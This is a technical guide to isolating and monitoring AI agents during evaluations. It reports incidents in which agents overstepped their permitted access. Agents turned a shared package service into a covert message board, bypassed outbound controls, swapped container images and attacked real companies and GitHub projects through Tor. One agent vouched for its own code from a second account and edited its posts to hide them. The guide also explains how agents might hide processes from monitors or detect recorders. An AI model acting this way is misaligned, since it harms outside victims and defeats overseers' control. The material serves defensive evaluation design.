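Suppose an evaluator puts a hardened container inside a VM. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, let the agent have a 5 per cent chance of leaving the container in a given run and, if it does, a 2 per cent chance of leaving the VM. If the barriers are independent, the chance of leaving both is

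$$p = 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1 per cent. The container makes the escape 20 times less likely than the VM alone would.

A common flaw breaks this multiplication. Let $c$ be the chance that one flaw takes the agent through both barriers at once. The total is then

$$p = c + (1 - c) \times 0.05 \times 0.02.$$

If $c$ is 0.5 per cent, an invented value, the result is about 0.6 per cent, six times the figure for independent barriers. Halving the chance of escaping the container would lower the total only from 0.60 to 0.55 per cent, because most of the risk comes from the common flaw.

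The October flaw shows why it can be hard to tell whether two barriers are independent. The Linux kernel's own security team scored it at 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it at 8.8 because they assumed an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. If they are right, a container inside the guest could have blocked the attack by withholding those privileges, but if an ordinary program could have sent the harmful packets, the container might have added no protection.

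The container and the VM are also less independent as barriers if the guest and host run the same Linux release. An agent might use a kernel flaw to escape its container, take over the hypervisor process through a separate flaw, and then use the kernel flaw again to gain control of the host. Running gVisor inside the VM would reduce this overlap, because the agent would first have to get past gVisor's own code.

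Even a small chance per run adds up. If each run independently has a chance $p$ of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in $n$ runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is about 63 per cent. Testing twelve models once on AgentCanary would take 5,952 runs, which raises the chance to 99.7 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent over 1,000 runs, the chance per run would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

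Runs on identical machines are rarely independent, because they share any flaw in the image or the host. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the host has a flaw, and every agent exploits it when it is there, the chance of at least one escape over 1,000 runs is only 0.1 per cent, but all 1,000 agents escape if it happens. The average number of escapes is one, the same as if each run had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of escape. Real evaluations probably fall between these two cases. In SandboxEscapeBench, even Mythos Preview sometimes failed against a weakness that it exploited in another attempt.

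Testing can't easily confirm that the risk is this small. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of escape per run is below 0.1 per cent, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent runs in which a capable agent tried and never succeeded. A new model or an undiscovered flaw could make that result out of date.

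## What the agent can reach without an escape

An agent can read a password left inside its environment without escaping. Evaluators and developers themselves open many routes to host data, usually because a task needs one or to save work. A stronger boundary doesn't close these routes.

### Openings that operators make

A mounted folder is a directory on the host that the operator makes visible inside the environment. Mounting the Python project saves the evaluator from copying it in and out, but it lets the agent read everything in the folder, including the version history and any settings file that contains a password. If the folder is writable, the agent can also change a script that the evaluator later runs on the host. A read-only mount prevents these changes, but the agent can still read the files.

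A container-control socket gives the agent much more access. Programs use this file to send commands to Docker's service, and developers sometimes mount it in a container so that a program there can start other containers. The service normally runs as root, so an agent that can use the socket can gain root access to the host. Help Net Security lists exposed Docker sockets, writable host folders and privileged containers among the weaknesses that frontier models exploited in SandboxEscapeBench, and says they still appear in real systems. The benchmark counts these cases as escapes, although the operator has already given the agent the means to control the host.

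Some sandboxes leave openings for the user's convenience. Nagashima shares the clipboard between host and guest so that users can copy login links into a trusted browser, and accepts that this may expose whatever else is on it to the guest. If someone copies a password on the host during a run, the agent may be able to read it. Prasakis's SideKernel also shares the clipboard in both directions, carries over the user's Claude login from the Mac's password store, and copies the user's Claude skills into the sandbox. An unattended evaluation needs none of this, and the copied skills could distort the score by giving the agent instructions that another evaluator's agent lacks.

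SSH can let the guest use a key that stays on the host. A small program on the host holds the key and answers login requests that the guest forwards. An agent in the guest can't copy the key, but it can use it to log in to other machines for as long as the connection lasts. KVM-Agent turns this forwarding off.

Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any programs it starts. Developers often put passwords in them, and a single command prints them all. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which presents a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, configuration files that any user could read, and the agents' working folders. The remedy was to run a proxy like Tracekit Box's in a second container beside each agent's. The proxy adds the keys to requests and limits the requests'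 rate, size and destination.

A machine rented from a cloud provider often has its own identity, which lets its programs use other services in the same account. These programs get temporary credentials from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. simedw (2026), in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, points out that an agent with open network access can install the packages it needs but can also contact this service on AWS.

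Kubernetes similarly places a token for its own management interface in each container as a file by default. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes sandboxes that should have no such token, and a monitor that can kill any process that tries to open the file anyway. The paper also treats an agent's identity as an off switch. If all of the agent's routes to the outside require that identity, revoking it stops the agent even if its container keeps running.

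When an agent product runs inside the boundary, the agent can often reach the product's model token. The token may let the agent run up costs or use other models on the same account. Nagashima recommends a spending cap enforced by the provider, since a budget alert doesn't stop usage, and warns that the agent's token must not grant permission to raise the cap.

A package mirror stores software packages internally so that the environment doesn't have to contact public sites. But the mirror is itself a program, usually with an internet connection. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that if an agent can take over a service it is allowed to contact, it can also reach whatever that service can reach. NVIDIA also warns that data could leave OpenShell through any site the policy allows.

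Evaluators can plant fake credentials to test whether an agent takes credentials it finds. *Position* (2026), a paper on keeping AI systems controllable, put fake cloud keys, database addresses, mail passwords and a private SSH key in each agent's working folder before testing. Fake keys can also serve as an alarm in an ordinary evaluation, because no legitimate solution needs them.

### Code that the agent hands in

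An agent's finished work can reach data that the agent itself couldn't. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build AI tools for biology. To score a tool, the researchers had to run it on secret test data, so the agent's code ran close to the answers.

The researchers used separate Kubernetes environments for the agent and the scorer. The agent could connect only to listed sites for installing packages, and the scorer had no network access. Before scoring, they stopped all the agent's processes so that none could keep improving the tool after time ran out. The submitted tool then ran separately from the scoring code, under an account that couldn't read the answers. The researchers also compared fingerprints of the submitted files before and after scoring and rejected any that had changed.

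This division is harder to reproduce in the Python repair task, because a test and the code it tests normally run in the same process. The agent could submit code that looks up the expected result when the hidden tests run. An evaluator can run these tests in a second environment without a network, so that the code can't send the answers out, but someone still has to check the patch for code that reads the test files.

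### What OpenClaw learned about AISI

Even an environment without useful passwords contains information about its owner. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test with OpenClaw, the open-source agent program that AgentCanary also used. AISI placed OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, AISI blocked all outside network access except through internal proxies to language models. Pignati (2026) adds in *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* that the sandbox was a Docker container in a Kubernetes cluster on AWS.

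The first two columns below give AISI's findings. The third is an inference from how virtual machines work.

| What OpenClaw inferred | Source of the clue | Would a VM have hidden it? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's name | Domain names in network settings and security certificates | No |
| An employee's full name | A username in the container's DNS settings | No |
| The cloud provider and hardware | Hardware identifiers and system version strings | Partly |
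| How AISI routes and authenticates model requests | OpenClaw's own configuration files | No |
| A timeline of AISI's research | The names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models | No |

A hypervisor can present a generic processor to the guest, and the guest reports the version of its own kernel, not the host's. The other clues came from settings and services that AISI would have had to supply to a VM too.

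AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, and OpenClaw repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. According to Pignati, AISI first added a proxy that inserted the real credentials, and it replaced the revealing DNS entries with generic ones. OpenClaw connected directly to the services behind the proxy and read AISI's name in their certificates. AISI then forced all of the agent's traffic through the proxy. OpenClaw could still ask the model service for its list of models, so AISI allowed only requests that generate content.

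An observer machine would have forced all traffic through one point from the start, but it wouldn't have hidden the list of models unless someone had also written a rule against requesting it.

AISI told OpenClaw to investigate, so the test shows what an agent could find but doesn't measure how often an agent with an ordinary task would look. Pignati notes that the exposed keys were short-lived and gave only narrow access, so their exposure was less serious than it sounds.

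Besides stolen keys, AISI is concerned that an agent could reveal what it has learned in a request to an outside website, which many evaluations allow. The agent might do this through its own reasoning or because of hostile text on a page. OpenClaw also concluded that it was in an evaluation. An agent that knows this may behave differently from usual, or deliberately do badly to seem less capable.

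AISI points out that removing every detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment also suggests a test. Evaluators could instead use neutral names that look normal in a real project, and give each run a random label in place of an employee's username. This should protect the employee, though a capable agent may still work out that it is being tested.

### A package service that linked OpenAI's runs

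The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started in a setup that looks strong. According to OpenAI, each run had its own container inside a virtual machine. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, so that an agent couldn't open the network just by taking over its container. Software packages came through an internal proxy, which the models later attacked.

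Many runs shared one credential for the package service. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents discovered such notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board. They needed only the shared credential, not a software flaw. The agents could now help one another from separate containers. They could also pass findings to later runs, because the notes remained after a run ended and its container was deleted.

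By late May, agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, removed the shared credential from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents were passing messages through folder names in the package service instead of through files.

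On 9 July, an agent gained administrator rights in the VM around its container. When it tried to connect to the internet, the outbound controls still blocked it, because they didn't depend on the VM. The agent then got around them through the package service, which had internet access and which the controls had to let the agent reach.

The package service also stored images for starting new containers. One agent replaced a trusted image there with its own so that a machine it was supposed to attack would start from it. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the replacement. The attempt shows that a fresh environment is clean only if agents can't change the image it starts from.

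Agents used the message board mostly to discuss tasks that OpenAI had never seen answered correctly. These were 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Removing these tasks would probably have given the agents less reason to look for a way out.

GitLab recommends four measures for any package service that untrusted programs can reach:

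- Block the administrative functions, which a program that only downloads packages never needs.
- Let the service connect only to the package sites it serves.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections or large amounts of outgoing data.
- Secure the service as if it were open to the internet.

The limit on connections looks the most valuable, provided that something outside the service, such as an observer machine, enforces it. GitLab's account, written two weeks before OpenAI's full report, described an escape that took about an hour. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents had been probing the service for two months, so an evaluator would have had far more time to notice than GitLab's account suggests.

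On 20 July, OpenAI began requiring a microVM for every run on the affected research platform. It initially denied these runs all outbound access, and it blocked the package service before removing it altogether. OpenAI's plan for its research infrastructure goes further:

- High-risk or untrusted code has to run in VM-based sandboxes.
- Two independent layers of controls, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, limit what these runs can contact.
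- High-risk runs can't reach the internet directly or through another service. Where a workflow needs web content, they may use only a service that supplies cached copies.
- Neither a run nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that runs can still reach.
- OpenAI's own models will regularly search for gaps in these protections.

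The microVMs make it harder for an agent to escape from its sandbox to the host machine. They wouldn't have prevented the message board or stopped an agent from attacking the package service over a permitted connection, so the changes to shared services and outbound traffic are more likely to prevent a repeat.

### Internet access that Anthropic didn't know about

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that reached the internet without having to break through a boundary. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude reached the internet through the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and broke into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents affecting three organisations.

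In each task, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

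Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic didn't report how many of those runs had an open connection, so we can't calculate from these figures the chance that an agent with one will attack someone.

Anthropic contrasts its case with OpenAI's, in which the models exploited an unknown flaw. Claude used an open path and simple methods, such as trying weak passwords. A stronger boundary around the machine would have made no difference. The evaluations ran on infrastructure without access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic's data, but Claude still harmed outsiders.

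An observer layout would have made this mistake less likely, because the agent has no route to the internet unless someone builds one through the observer. The layout wouldn't have helped if the two companies had disagreed about what the observer should allow. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports a similar mistake at the security company Horizon3.ai in 2019, when a misconfigured firewall let an early agent out of its developer's home network.

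Anthropic concludes that it and Irregular should have checked every path to the internet before the evaluations and watched the logs during them. The prompt could also have stated which systems were off limits. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic has since planned new rules for outside testers and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

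In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic also noted that, unlike in OpenAI's case, its newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic later took a harsher view. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes it as blaming poor operational security and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a further assessment, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added a test in which the environment is misconfigured and the task has no permitted solution.

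A warning in the prompt is a weak substitute for closing the internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions the incident at AISI that summer, in which the testers had deliberately turned on internet access.

### One workstation under three layouts

Suppose an evaluator runs the Python repair task on a rented cloud workstation. The machine has a project folder, the evaluator's SSH keys and a cloud identity. The evaluator also has tokens for the model and for a package mirror on another computer. In every layout, the agent gets a copy of the project, and the harness runs on the host, where the SSH keys and the model token stay.

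The remaining settings follow the designs described earlier:

- **Single-use VM:** The guest contains the mirror token. A firewall inside the guest blocks the cloud's metadata service, as KVM-Agent's default rules would.
- **Hardened container:** The container also contains the mirror token, but the firewall runs on the host, as in Winninger's configuration.
- **Observer layout:** The agent can reach the network only through the observer, which blocks the metadata service and adds the mirror token to the agent's requests.

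The table shows what the agent can read at each stage. In the observer layout, the agent may take over the observer without controlling the host, so the boundary can fail in two ways.

| Layout and stage | Project folder | SSH keys | Cloud identity | Mirror token | Model token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VM:** at the start | Copy | No | No | Yes | No |
| **VM:** as administrator inside | Copy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
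| **VM:** after the boundary fails | Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Container:** at the start | Copy | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Container:** as administrator inside | Copy | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Container:** after the boundary fails | Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Observer:** at the start | Copy | No | No | No | No |
| **Observer:** as administrator inside | Copy | No | No | No | No |
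| **Observer:** after the agent takes over the observer | Copy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Observer:** after the agent takes over the host | Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent with administrator rights in the VM can read the cloud identity because it can remove the guest's firewall. The container protects the identity better only because its firewall is on the host. If the evaluator moves the VM's firewall to the host too, the two layouts protect the identity equally well.

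The mirror token is likewise safer in the observer layout because of where the evaluator put it. A proxy on the host could add the same token to requests from a VM or a container. The agent could still use the mirror but couldn't copy the token and use it elsewhere.

One careless setting can undo the advantages of all three layouts. If the evaluator shares the whole home directory to save time, the agent can read the SSH keys from the start in any of them. If the agent's own program runs inside the environment with a real model token, the last column also changes to "yes" from the start. An evaluator can catch many of these mistakes by running a short script inside the environment before the agent starts, first as the agent's user and then as administrator. The script should list the environment variables and shared folders, search for key files and try to contact the metadata service.

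### What the layout changes

The choice of layout matters mainly when an agent attacks the boundary. It determines how hard the host is to reach and whether an intermediate machine holds only some of the credentials. Once an agent controls the host, only a design like Airlock's might still keep the observer's credentials secret, and even then the SSH keys on the host would be exposed.

An agent in a container can learn the host's kernel version and usually its processor type, while a VM can hide both. Hiding them makes it slightly harder for the agent to identify the evaluator's infrastructure or choose a suitable attack.

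Only configuration determines which folders the evaluator shares, which variables and tokens enter the environment, whether the clipboard works and which sites the agent may contact. The evaluator also has to decide whether runs share anything. None of the three layouts would have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving notes for one another, because each would have let them use the package service. Giving each run its own package mirror and token, and deleting both afterwards, would have removed that channel in all three layouts.

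## What evaluators can see and whether the record can be trusted

Evaluators can tell whether an agent used an opening such as a shared credential only if a program recorded it and someone read the record. How much the program records and whether the agent can alter the record depend mainly on where the program runs.

### Five places to record from

| Recording place | What it captures | What it misses | Cost | Who could alter the record |
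|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript | The model's messages, its tool requests and the text that comes back | Whatever programs do without printing it | Almost none, because the harness handles this text anyway | Anyone with access to the harness; an agent with root can fake the replies |
| Program inside the guest | Processes, files and connections, by name | Everything after the agent disables it | Some processor time, and a version for each operating system | An agent with root |
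| Host kernel, beneath a container | Program starts, file access and connections | The agent's reasons, and the contents of encrypted traffic | Usually a few per cent of the running time | Host administrators, or an agent that escapes |
| Hypervisor, beneath a VM | Memory, processor registers, disk blocks and packets | Names and meanings, until a tool reconstructs them | From about 1 per cent for occasional scans to many times the normal running time | Host administrators, or an agent that escapes; an agent that controls the guest's kernel can mislead the tool |
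| Observer machine | The network requests and file operations it carries | Work that stays inside the agent's machine | A second machine, and a short delay for each request | The observer's administrators, or an agent that takes it over |

The harness records the model's requests itself, so the record of them is reliable even when the replies from the agent's environment are not. The transcript's main strength is that it often includes the model's stated reasons, which the other recorders usually do not capture.

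Li and colleagues compare AgentCanary with seven earlier security benchmarks and report that none of the seven collects a system-level record of the run.

A monitor inside the guest can name every process and file because it gets this information from the guest's kernel, but an agent that takes over the guest also takes over the monitor. *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (Garfinkel and Rosenblum, 2003) explains that moving the monitor out of the machine and onto the network makes it harder to attack but gives it a poor view of what happens inside. The paper adds that a compromised monitor may go on to report misleading data. This could harm an evaluation more than a missing record would.

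KVM-Agent's setup and job logs help users diagnose faults, but Nagashima accepts that they aren't a tamper-evident audit trail, because the guest's root user can write to them. Sending each entry out of the guest immediately would protect entries written before a takeover.

An observer machine keeps its record outside the agent's machine from the start. But Abdollahi and colleagues state that Airlock doesn't provide a complete trace of the agent's computation or establish the intent behind an action that the policy allows. If an agent opens an encrypted answer file and decrypts it in memory, the observer can record only that the agent opened the file.

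### Why the host can watch a container directly

The host's kernel handles a container's system calls, so a recorder on the host only has to copy information the kernel already holds in a usable form, such as which process opened which file. With a VM, the host receives at most requests for blocks of a virtual disk.

The common way to record such events on Linux is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. According to *AgentSight* (2025), the kernel checks that each program will finish and use memory safely. An evaluator can attach an eBPF program to the system call that starts other programs, and so record each new program's name, arguments and parent process.

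A kernel trace doesn't explain why events happened. Installing one Python package can produce thousands of file events, with nothing to show which model message led to them. AgentSight, the tool the paper presents, therefore records system calls and also captures the agent's encrypted exchange with the model as readable text. An analyst can then match a burst of activity with the message that came before it.

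*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this matching fails when an action happens later or through an unrelated process. Suppose the model writes a script and asks the system's scheduler to run it in an hour. The scheduler starts the script, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent's, and by then the model has sent many other messages. AgentLoupe labels each exchange with the model inside the kernel and attaches that label to the processes, threads, files and connections that result. The script therefore still carries the label of the exchange that produced it. Bao and colleagues report an average overhead below 8 per cent.

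*Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a tracer for processes and files, including short-lived child processes that may continue after the agent program's own log of an action has ended. Because Linux reuses process numbers, one of the tracer's two versions relies less on them and ties its records to the lifetime of each process and file. The tracer added 0.2 to 3.5 per cent to the running time. It reconstructed the expected chain of events in the scenario its developers tested.

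These rates would add between 4 seconds and about two and a half minutes to a half-hour run. The figures come from the tools' own developers, so an evaluator should repeat the measurement with real tasks. Matching events to messages is easier when the harness runs outside the container, as Inspect does, because the harness already has the model's messages and only needs to record which process each tool request started.

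Host-kernel tracing has other weaknesses. A tracer normally puts events in a buffer for another program to collect, and some can be lost if the agent produces them too quickly. Hawk's stricter microVM settings instead make each program wait for the recorder before it starts, which slows the run. Under gVisor, a tracer in the host's kernel mostly records gVisor's system calls instead of the agent's, so the evaluator has to collect the record from gVisor itself. Because the container and the tracer depend on the same kernel, an agent that takes control of that kernel can stop or falsify the trace.

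### The semantic gap beneath a virtual machine

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed watching a VM through its hypervisor, a technique they called virtual machine introspection. The hypervisor can access all of the guest's memory, registers and devices, and it can intervene when the guest performs certain operations, such as writing to protected memory.

But the hypervisor handles numbered pages of memory and numbered blocks of disk, with no indication of which process or file they belong to. Researchers call this difference the semantic gap. To list the processes in a Linux guest, an introspection tool has to take these steps:

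1. It reads the processor register that points to the guest's page tables, which translate the addresses that programs use into places in memory.
2. It finds the start of the kernel's process list, using debugging information for that exact kernel.
3. It interprets the bytes there as a process record, according to the kernel's own definition of one.
4. It copies out the name, user and other details, follows the pointer to the next record and repeats the process.

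To find a process's open files, the tool has to follow more pointers. If the guest has moved some of the data to disk, the tool also has to read the disk.

*SoK*, a 2014 survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues, cites a count of 29,488 core data structures of 231 types in one running Linux kernel. A new version of Linux appeared every two or three months, and even a different compiler could change the layout of these structures, so developers of hand-written tools couldn't keep up. Researchers built tools that work out the layout by analyzing the source code or observing a clean guest. An evaluator has an easier job than a cloud company because the evaluator chooses the guest image and can prepare the tool for one kernel.

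Jain and colleagues divide the semantic gap into two problems. They call the engineering work of building introspection tools the weak semantic gap and consider it largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the problem of inspecting a guest whose kernel an attacker controls, and it was still open when they wrote. For example, Linux tracks processes in more than one place, so an attacker who controls the kernel can remove a process from the list an introspection tool reads without stopping it.

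The strong gap matters for single-use VMs because evaluators choose them so they can give the agent root. The guest starts from a known image, so the tool works properly at first, but an agent with root can often load its own code into the guest's kernel. The evaluator can have the hypervisor block changes to that kernel, but this excludes tasks that need new kernel modules. Some evidence remains sound either way. For example, an agent can hide a process from the tool, but any packets the process sends still have to pass through the virtual network card.

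Garfinkel and Rosenblum's prototype, Livewire, compared the processes it found in the guest's memory with the list that ordinary commands inside the guest returned. A mismatch meant that someone had tampered with the guest, whichever part they had changed. The check worked especially well against rootkits, which hide an intruder's activity. An evaluation harness could check replies from the control channel in the same way. If the environment reports no background processes but memory contains one, the reply is false. Another Livewire check stopped all the kernel backdoors in the test by blocking changes to sensitive parts of the kernel.

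Livewire's checks for rare events added no measurable delay until one occurred, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected that monitoring every system call could add a lot of overhead. Scanning memory at intervals adds less but misses brief events. One system in Jain and colleagues' survey took 50 milliseconds per scan and scanned every five seconds, for an overhead of 1 per cent. Those scans would catch only about 4 per cent of commands that run for 0.2 seconds, because most would start and finish between scans. A working host-kernel trace of a container should include nearly all such commands.

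Jain and colleagues also cite a system with overheads of 9.3 to 500 times. They note that a desktop computer may have an idle processor core for the analysis, but a busy cloud server doesn't. If each of 50 concurrent runs needed its own extra core, the evaluator would have to pay for 50 more cores.

Like other recorders on the host, an introspection tool has to read data that the agent may have written. A list that loops back on itself could keep a tool that doesn't check for loops reading forever. Garfinkel and Rosenblum advise treating everything from the guest as tainted and giving the tool few privileges. They suggest running it in a separate VM, which would then be a kind of observer machine. The host can't use introspection on Airlock's agent because the agent runs in a confidential VM.

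### Memory and disk snapshots

An evaluator can also pause the guest when the run ends or an alarm goes off, take a snapshot of its memory and disk, and examine the snapshot elsewhere. Garfinkel and Rosenblum suggest comparing such a snapshot with a known clean state or keeping it as evidence of a compromise. The agent can't interfere with the analysis, though it may have removed evidence before the snapshot.

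The guest's memory shows what was active, but the evaluator has to copy it to a memory image before the host switches the guest off. According to Jain and colleagues, the forensic tool Volatility can extract running processes, network connections, kernel modules and the contents of a process's memory from a memory image. The image may also contain decrypted text and keys that never reached the disk.

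Evaluators can compare the disk with the base image to see which files the agent added, changed or removed. Parts of a deleted file may survive until the guest reuses the space. A container's changed files are usually in a folder on the host, where they are easy to copy. But a container has no machine memory of its own, so the evaluator has to save the memory of individual processes.

Neither copy shows the order of events. The disk contains the final text of a log file but usually no record of who changed it or how often. Jain and colleagues point out that a single snapshot can't reveal multi-step violations. In their example, a malicious kernel module sends out an application's data without leaving a trace of which process or connection the data came from.

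Storage limits how many snapshots an evaluator can keep. Saving 2 GiB of memory for each of AgentCanary's 5,952 runs would take about 11.6 TiB before compression. It makes more sense to keep the changed disk data from every run but the memory only from runs that raised an alarm or scored surprisingly well. Memory images need careful protection because they contain any access tokens that were in use.

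### One file, from download to deletion

Suppose that during the Python repair, the agent writes a short script and asks the harness to run it. The script downloads and starts a program. The program runs for one second, during which it removes a line from a local log and sends data to an outside server over an encrypted connection. The script then deletes the program and prints "done".

The table applies to a setup in which the agent has root and the recorder inside the guest keeps its records there. The hypervisor scans memory every five seconds and logs the packets that leave the guest. The observer machine decrypts web traffic and provides the agent's disk. The evaluator takes the snapshot ten minutes later.

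| Recording place | Download | Running the program | Log edit | Connection | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness transcript | Command and web address | Command and printed output | Nothing | Nothing | Command |
| Program inside the guest | File, process and address | Name and arguments | File and process | Process and address | File and process |
| Host kernel, beneath a container | File, process and address | Name and arguments | File and process | Process and address | File and process |
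| Hypervisor, beneath a VM | Address and amount of data | A one-in-five chance of catching the process | Changed disk blocks | Address and amount of data | Perhaps changed disk blocks |
| Observer machine | Address and contents | That the guest opened the file | That the guest changed the log | Address and contents | File name and time |
| Snapshot after the run | Perhaps fragments of the file | Perhaps fragments in memory | The log's final text | Probably nothing | That the file is missing |

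The recorder inside the guest and the tracer on the host capture the same events, but an evaluator can't trust them equally. If the program edited the guest recorder's log, the rest of that recorder's records are doubtful too.

An investigator would probably most want the contents of the downloaded program, and only the observer can reliably keep them. The file may never have reached the virtual disk, because Linux normally holds new data in memory for several seconds before writing it out, and the script deleted the file within that time. An evaluator who uses a container can preserve the contents by sending downloads through a proxy that keeps a copy.

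A container run with such a proxy can produce an almost complete account. The transcript shows what the model asked for, the kernel trace shows that the program ran and edited the log, and the proxy has the file and the data that left. In a VM, the evaluator can get the transcript and the proxy's records in the same way, but can't easily tell which process edited the log. A recorder inside the guest that sends its entries out immediately can identify the process, until the agent takes control of the recorder.

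To combine these records, the evaluator needs a common run number and clock. An agent with root can change the guest's clock, so it is safer to use the time each entry arrived outside the guest.

### Signs that someone is recording

An agent may notice that it is in a VM or that a recorder is active. Garfinkel and Rosenblum considered it almost impossible to hide a VM, because some operations take longer or shorter than on physical hardware. Jain and colleagues note that introspection can leave further signs, since scanning a guest's memory disturbs the timing of its memory access and pausing the guest leaves gaps in its clock. An attacker who can predict the next scan could remove the evidence just before it. Jain and colleagues also mention "split-personality" malware, which behaves differently when it detects that someone is analysing it.

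These findings concern malware, whose developers can program it to look for a monitor. They show that software can detect monitoring, but not that an AI agent would behave differently if it detected monitoring.

The evidence from agents in the incidents and tests above is indirect, because it concerns their beliefs about their tasks and does not measure the effect of a recorder. OpenClaw worked out from its surroundings that it was in an evaluation, and Anthropic's newest model stopped an attack when it recognised that the target was real. Signs of virtualization may not suggest a test, since much ordinary software runs in VMs.

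An evaluator could measure how a visible recorder affects agents' behaviour by running the same task with and without one, while a second recorder outside the agent's environment records both sets of runs. Suppose agents take shortcuts in 20 per cent of ordinary runs but only 10 per cent of visibly monitored ones. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the evaluator would need about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

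### What AISI's monitoring caught in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations from 25 July until a network alert on 28 July. AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, with an older one. It made 122 runs across seven models, using VMs to separate the agents from its other systems. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

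On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on the software site GitHub. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert.

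AISI then reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scans and manual analysis by experts, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. In the table, the nine runs for Mythos 5 and the row for the other models are calculated by subtraction from AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
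| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The rate of nine runs in 43 (21 per cent) doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would start such activity by itself. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which also left public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these.

AISI was partly lucky to get the alert. The agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and Tor traffic stands out. If the agent had used only ordinary encrypted connections, its posts to GitHub might have looked much like the downloads AISI had allowed.

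The network alert couldn't show what the agent was trying to do. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this activity. The agent used a second account to vouch for its own code. According to a summary of its reasoning, it planned to delay that account's comment to make it look independent. A packet log would contain the timing of the two posts but not the plan.

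When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent also edited its earlier GitHub activity to make it look harmless. This could have misled an evaluator who relied on the public pages, but a transcript that the agent can't alter preserves the original requests. Even with the transcripts, AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

The VMs held, and AISI found that no agent had tried to break out of one. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. With that access and without the filters, he found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising. AISI says that it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It is now making several changes:

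- It is building such controls into its cyber ranges, and staff will have to justify any internet access.
- It is introducing monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- It will design evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit in advance what the model could do.
- It is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, because faulty prompts had led agents in some runs to believe otherwise.

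AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time, and it plans to work with METR on an independent review of the incident.

### Recording, noticing and stopping

Recording an action, noticing it and stopping it are separate abilities. At AISI, at least two days passed between the first unsanctioned action and the alert, but the staff then needed less than an hour to stop every run. Stopping them within a minute would have made little difference, while an alert on the first malicious post could have prevented most of what followed. OpenAI had the opposite problem with its package service, where an alert came but the staff on call let the run continue.

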